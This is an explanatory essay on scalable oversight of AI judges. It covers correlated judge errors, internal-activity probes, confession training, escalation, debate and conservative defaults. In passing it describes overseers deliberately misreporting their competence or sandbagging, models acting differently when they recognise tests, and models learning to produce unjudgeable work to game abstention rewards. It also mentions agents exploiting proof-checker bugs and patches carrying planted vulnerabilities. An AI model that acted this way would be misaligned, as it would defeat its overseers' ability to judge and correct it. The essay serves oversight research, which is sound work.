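
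Using stronger judges may make the problem worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The measure, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), removes this part:

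$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would agree if each picked answers according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often unrelated models would agree if they gave the right answer the same average probability as these two do. If the two models in the example agreed on 94% of questions, $\kappa_p$ would be 0.67, and both would be wrong on 7% of questions instead of 1%.

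Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

Judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's written answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65. If similarity causes the higher scores, which these correlations don't prove, a judge will tend to approve another judge's overconfident verdicts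 when it shares the mistaken beliefs behind them.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their votes provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker judges can bring in more independent evidence without improving the verdict. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones had the equivalent of 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. The study used trusted labels to measure the correlations, and an operator would also need such labels to know how much evidence a unanimous vote provides.

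Disagreement between judges can prove that at least one is overconfident, even without labels. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, starts from the fact that two judges who give different verdicts on a case can't both be right. Suppose two judges disagree on 30 of 100 proofs. They must have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one judge is wrong on 15 or more. If each reported an average confidence of 95%, that implies about 5 errors each. At least one judge overstated its confidence by 10 points or more, though nobody can tell which.

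Corrada-Emmanuel's example seems to contain a mistake. In it, two graders judge 25 comparisons, each of which ends in a win for model A, a win for model B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the graders can't both be more than 50% right on each kind of result. But their verdicts are compatible with an answer key of 5 wins for A, 15 for B and 5 ties, which would make both graders at least 60% right on each kind. The general method is still sound. Its main weakness is that it can never flag judges that agree on a wrong answer.

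### Reading confidence from internal activity

An operator with access to a model's internals can look for signs of failure in its activity instead of relying on its report. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, did this with three small open models that worked on tasks in a Bash terminal, an SQL database and Python. Their probe averages the activity in the model's last layer at the end of each action, reduces it to 64 numbers and predicts from these whether the run will succeed. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the average probability the model gave to each piece of text it wrote.

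| Model | Bash, text probability | Bash, probe | SQL, text probability | SQL, probe | Python, text probability | Python, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

A stronger rival method, which tracked how the text probabilities changed over a run, scored between 0.58 and 0.80. In every setting, this probe or a second one that tracked changes in internal activity scored higher. The study didn't compare the probes with another model that read the whole transcript, so we can't tell how much of the information was available only inside the model.

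Every run used to train the probes had to be labeled a success or a failure. Unit tests and other automatic checks supplied these labels for 200 Bash tasks, 1,014 SQL tasks and 971 Python tasks. Mammen and colleagues trained each probe on four fifths of one set of tasks and tested it on the rest, so the results don't show whether a probe would work on harder or unfamiliar tasks. The models were also doing tasks rather than judging them.

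Results for judges are weaker. The probes in *Calibrating LLM Judges* were trained on a dataset of about 23,000 labeled comparisons. On JudgeBench, their AUROC for detecting wrong verdicts averaged 0.62 across seven judges, with a range of 0.52 to 0.71. The judges' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60, so the probes were hardly better at detecting errors, although their probabilities were better calibrated. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't work in fields where no true verdicts are available.

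### When an overseer misreports on purpose

An overseer can be honestly mistaken about its competence, but it may also have reasons to misreport it. It might overstate its competence if training rewards it for verdicts that operators accept, or understate it if abstaining helps it avoid penalties.

Scoring rules only weakly discourage small misstatements. Under the Brier score, raising a report from an honest 75% to 80% adds 0.0025 to the average penalty, so even a small reward for reaching an 80% threshold would make the exaggeration worthwhile.

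Tests with hidden answers can expose overstated competence, since a judge can't reliably give correct verdicts on questions beyond its ability. Understatement is harder to detect. A high score proves that a judge can do at least that well, but a low score may reflect either inability or deliberate underperformance. Probes could help because they don't rely on the model's own report, but the studies above trained and tested them on ordinary failures, not deliberate ones. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could undermine any of these methods.

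### Training models to confess

Developers can also try rewarding honest reporting. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. It receives a separate reward based only on its honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the main answer, so the model gains no reward by hiding it.

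In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it didn't confess must be higher, unless it broke its instructions every time. In another experiment, a weak grader scored both outputs. The model learned to get credit for answers that didn't meet the length requirements, but it eventually confessed to nearly all of these failures.

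The grader doesn't need to know whether the model followed its instructions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an honest admission is easier to produce and verify than a convincing lie. Suppose a lie would fool the grader half the time. The model does better by confessing honestly if the grader accepts a true admission more often than that, which is likely when the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

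This argument works only if the model knows what it did wrong. A judge trained this way might admit that it skipped a document or guessed at a step in a proof, but it can't confess to a false step that it sincerely believes. The results fit this limit, since almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't noticed. The list of uncertainties is the part closest to a competence report, but the 4.4% figure doesn't measure the list's accuracy.

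Honesty about mistakes may still carry over to honesty about intentions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and then also admitted hidden objectives. This doesn't show that training a model to admit deliberate violations helps it notice honest errors. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what its operators ask about but leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

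## What should happen when an overseer says it cannot judge?

When an overseer abstains, its operator can supply more evidence, pass the case to a better judge, run a mechanical check or hold the work back. Which of these helps depends on why the overseer abstained. Passing cases to another judge removes few errors if that judge fails on the same cases. If the work comes from a model in training, a careless rule for handling abstentions can teach the model to produce work that nobody can judge.

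### Matching the response to the reason

An overseer that cannot judge for lack of evidence needs more evidence, but a case beyond its ability should go to a stronger judge or an expert. The overseer may give the wrong reason, as the models in Ling and colleagues' study did when they called answerable questions unanswerable. An operator can test the reason by adding the evidence and asking again, much as the system that searches the web before abstaining does. If the overseer still declines when it has everything a good judge would need, it probably lacks the ability.

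For reward models, a statistical method can help separate the two. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model that estimates how much better one reply is than another and measures how far the pair lies from its training data. A near-tie on familiar material may mean that people have no clear preference, so a stronger judge would add little. On unfamiliar material, the reward model probably lacks relevant training, so the researchers sent those pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench for this rule and for sending the same number of pairs at random.

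| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Unfamiliar pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The unfamiliarity score is informative, since it beat random selection, but this doesn't show that it works better than referring the near-ties. The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the combined system to train a chatbot. The chatbot's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 28.5% with random referrals and 29.8% with referrals of unfamiliar pairs.

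### When a program can check the work

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean code. There was no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Nobody could have judged the argument by reading it in a day, but the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct one day after its release.

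The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how a formal proof was checked. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independent programs checked the proof, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. People only had to judge whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody had tailored it to the proof. The people checking the result had to understand a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines of argument.

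That remaining judgement can matter a great deal. OpenAI proved in 2026 that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time when an outside force acts on it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, this establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem, the two that allow such a force. The proof doesn't settle what happens without one. Lean would accept a correct proof for either case, so a reader has to know which one was wanted. If an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, it may prove something easier than its operator intended.

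The checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people feared an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unprompted. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, which are unlikely to share a bug. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, also written by Breitner, comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

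Most work that overseers judge has no formal statement that a program could check. For example, no program can prove that a clinical note includes everything important. But a program can still do part of the checking. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, code confirms that each quotation appears in the cited passage, and a model judges only what the quotation establishes.

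### How many errors escalation leaves

Passing a case to another judge, tool or person after an abstention is called escalation. Suppose a judge receives 1,000 cases. It accepts 700, with an error rate of 5%, and passes 300 to a second judge, which gets 15% of them wrong. The first judge leaves 35 errors and the second leaves 45, for a total of 80. If $c$ is the first judge's coverage, $e_1$ its accepted error rate and $e_2$ the second judge's error rate on the cases it receives, the overall error rate is

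$$c\,e_1 + (1-c)\,e_2 = 0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 8\%.$$

If the first judge had decided the other 300 cases itself and got 120 wrong, it would have made 155 errors in total, so escalation prevents 75 of them.

But an operator often knows only the second judge's error rate on ordinary cases, and these 300 are unusually hard. Suppose the second judge would make 150 errors on all 1,000 cases, also 15%, but mostly on the cases where the first judge fails.

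| Who decides | Errors among the 700 | Errors among the 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 35 | 120 | 155 |
| Both, second judge's errors spread evenly | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Both, second judge fails on the same cases | 35 | 120 | 155 |

In the last row, escalation costs money and removes no errors. The second judge would have done slightly better alone, with 150 errors. Since judges' mistakes are often correlated, an operator should measure the second judge on a labeled sample of the cases the first one declined. Even a perfect second judge would leave 35 errors, because it never receives the cases the first judge accepted.

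A larger model is not always a better second judge. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a judge with 9 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 186 of 300 claims, while a judge from the same family with 27 billion parameters got only 156 right. The larger judges abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they decided. Having a model from another family audit the evidence also didn't make the result more independent of the original judge. The paper cites research in which judges' scores moved towards an earlier score in the prompt even when the judges were told to ignore it. A second judge should therefore decide before it sees the first verdict.

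### Escalating on a weak signal

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small open model starts each task and hands it to Claude Opus 5 if it seems likely to fail. These agents do tasks rather than judge them, but an overseer faces the same kind of decision about when to hand over.

The small model isn't asked how confident it is. The researchers recorded its internal activity on a set of earlier tasks and noted which attempts succeeded. For a new internal state $h$, the system computes

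$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{success}}(h) - d^2_{\text{failure}}(h),$$

where the two terms are squared distances from the average successful and failed states. A high score means that the state looks more like past failures. The system checks it once before the work begins and again after every action, and the researchers set the thresholds to hand over a chosen share of tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed. Opus 5 completed 72.9% when it did every task itself.

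| Small model | Alone | Random handover | LEASH | Tasks handed over by LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 64.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 51.1% |

With Qwen3.5, LEASH matched Opus 5 at 19.2% lower cost. Its apparent lead over Opus is just two tasks out of 262, a total inferred from the reported percentages. The score was useful even though it predicted failure during the work only weakly, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.58 for the two models with reported figures.

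After a handover, the small model becomes an observer. Every three steps, it reads what Opus has done and proposes its own next action. If its internal state then looks like a past failure, the system discards Opus's pending action and tells Opus to reconsider. With the observer, Qwen3.5's result rose from 67.9% to 73.7%, a gain of 15 tasks. But only 5 of those came from the 31 tasks where the observer intervened. The other 10 came from tasks where it never did, so most of the improvement was probably chance variation between runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the observer's effect.

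They also point out that their score estimates the small model's risk of failure, not how much a handover would help. Suppose the small model has a 40% chance of success on one task and Opus has 90%, while on another task the small model has 10% and Opus has 15%. A rule that escalates the task the small model is most likely to fail picks the second, and raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points instead of 50. Likewise, an operator with limited expert time should spend it on cases the expert can probably decide, not necessarily on those where the overseer is least confident.

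### How abstentions can reward work that nobody can judge

If the overseer's verdicts serve as training rewards, the model under review will adapt to them. Suppose approval earns +1, rejection −1 and abstention 0. A model with a 40% chance of approval can expect

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.2.$$

If a model scores 1 for work the overseer approves, −1 for work it rejects and 0 for work it says it can't judge, the model can benefit from being hard to judge. Work that the overseer can judge, with a chance $q$ of approval, scores $2q-1$ on average, so work it can't judge scores higher whenever $q$ is below 50%. The problem is therefore worst on hard tasks, where approval is less likely. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so the model could learn to produce long, obscure or poorly documented work without intending to evade judgment.

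Xu and colleagues' combined system shows how such a reward could arise by accident. When DeepSeek-R1 rates two replies as tied, the system sets the difference in reward between them to zero, which is sensible if people would also be indifferent. But each reply's training signal is its average difference from the other replies to the same prompt, so a reply that the judge can't rank against the others gets zero instead of the negative signal it would get if the judge recognised it as bad.

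The simplest remedy is to penalise abstention. If it earns $-k$, judgeable work scores higher whenever

$$q > \frac{1-k}{2}.$$

A penalty of 0.2 is just enough to remove the advantage of an abstention when the model has a 40% chance of approval, but at a 10% chance the penalty would have to be 0.8. Treating every abstention as a rejection removes the advantage completely, but it also penalises correct work that the overseer can't follow. The model then learns to stay within the overseer's competence, which would waste much of the value of a more capable model.

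An operator could instead send a random share $a$ of the abstentions to an expert and reward the model +1 if the expert approves the work and −1 if not. Auditing 10% and giving the rest 0 isn't enough, because if the expert would approve 40% of this work, its average reward is −0.02, still better than the −0.2 it would get if the expert judged all of it. Multiplying the audited rewards by $1/a$ restores the average to −0.2, but the rewards are then +10 or −10 in a tenth of cases and 0 otherwise, which makes training much noisier. The method also needs experts who can decide the cases.

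The operator can also leave cases where the overseer abstains out of training. The model then gets no reward for work the overseer can't judge, but it also gets no feedback on many of its hardest tasks. Whichever rule the operator chooses, tracking how often the overseer abstains on a fixed set of prompts is useful, because a rising rate during training may mean the model is learning to produce work that is harder to judge.

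Rewarding a model for clear explanations can make its work easier to judge, but it may also teach the model to explain its mistakes convincingly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that the errors that remain after training for human approval tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

### When no stronger judge exists

Escalation can't help if the best available judge declines and no expert can decide the case either. The best reply to this serious objection is debate, which is meant to leave a weak judge only a small question to decide.

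In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate on all nine sets of questions. However, consultancy is easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

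Kenton and colleagues found that judges clearly did better with debate than alone when only the debaters could read the source article and could show the judge quotations that a tool had verified. Giving the judge the article helped more. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, debate helped little or not at all. Debate in these experiments therefore mainly made up for missing evidence, while the frontier objection is about judges who lack ability. The models are from 2024, and the researchers did not train them to debate or to judge debates.

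This doubt remains after a later experiment. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. It compared debate with a procedure in which the two models look for the crux of their disagreement and may change their answers.

| What the weak judge had | Average accuracy |
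|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| A joint attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Debate's large advantage over no help is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two answers was always right and choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. The collaborative procedure beat 50%, but always trusting the more accurate adviser would have scored 64.6%. When the advisers agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, although well over a third of the agreed answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call these cases agreement traps. They assume that the advisers are generally honest. The procedure would be more useful for oversight if it often left a precise point for an expert to settle, but only 12 discussions ended in disagreement.

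Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can handle the research needed to show that a new AI system is safe. Some of the smaller questions that debate breaks this research into would still require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Someone must then combine the answers, and ten papers that share a false assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Existing debate methods have no good way to account for this. Bowkis and colleagues haven't tested their argument, but they propose doing so with questions that experts can judge and other people can't.

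They also distinguish between failing to find a safe method and wrongly believing that one has been found. An abstention can turn the second kind of failure into the first. Developers would still have no safe method, but they would know it and could delay the system's release.

### Falling back on a safe default

When nobody can judge a case, the operator can hold the work back or choose a more cautious action. Suppose each error means a loss of five units and each case held back a loss of one. Holding back all 300 declined cases in the earlier example leaves 35 errors, for a total loss of 475 units. Escalating them to a second judge whose errors are evenly spread loses 400 units plus the judge's fees, so escalation is better if the fees are below 0.25 units per case. If the second judge fails on the same cases as the first, escalation loses at least 775 units, and holding the work back is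 much better.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a less rigid default. A strong agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe baseline, and weaker overseers score them all. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a),$$

where $U$ is the agent's own rating and $\Delta$ measures how much the overseers' scores for the action differ from their scores for the baseline. A large $\lambda$ makes the system choose the baseline. After each action, the system updates

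$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if not, $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm and $\eta$ is the step size. With a 5% target, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ by as much as 19 safe ones lower it. In the long run, this keeps the rate of harm at or below the target, even if the kinds of case change.

They tested this on 300 software repairs. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal baseline patch and two that were more thorough. In about half the tasks, the most thorough patch contained a planted vulnerability. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the patches. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows what a lottery between the minimal and the most thorough patch would have solved with the same rate of vulnerable patches.

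| Rule | Vulnerable patches chosen | Tasks solved | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The system kept harm close to the target, but it solved at most four more tasks than the lottery would have. Most of the safety came from the baseline and the feedback, and the overseers' scores added little. At the 5% target, being cautious also halved the number of tasks the system solved, compared with no oversight.

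Like any check that relies on later outcomes, the method counts an undiscovered backdoor as safe. Overman and Bayati note that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred. The method also requires a safe default. An operator can usually leave a software change out for another week, but a hospital can't safely postpone every treatment that its overseer cannot judge.
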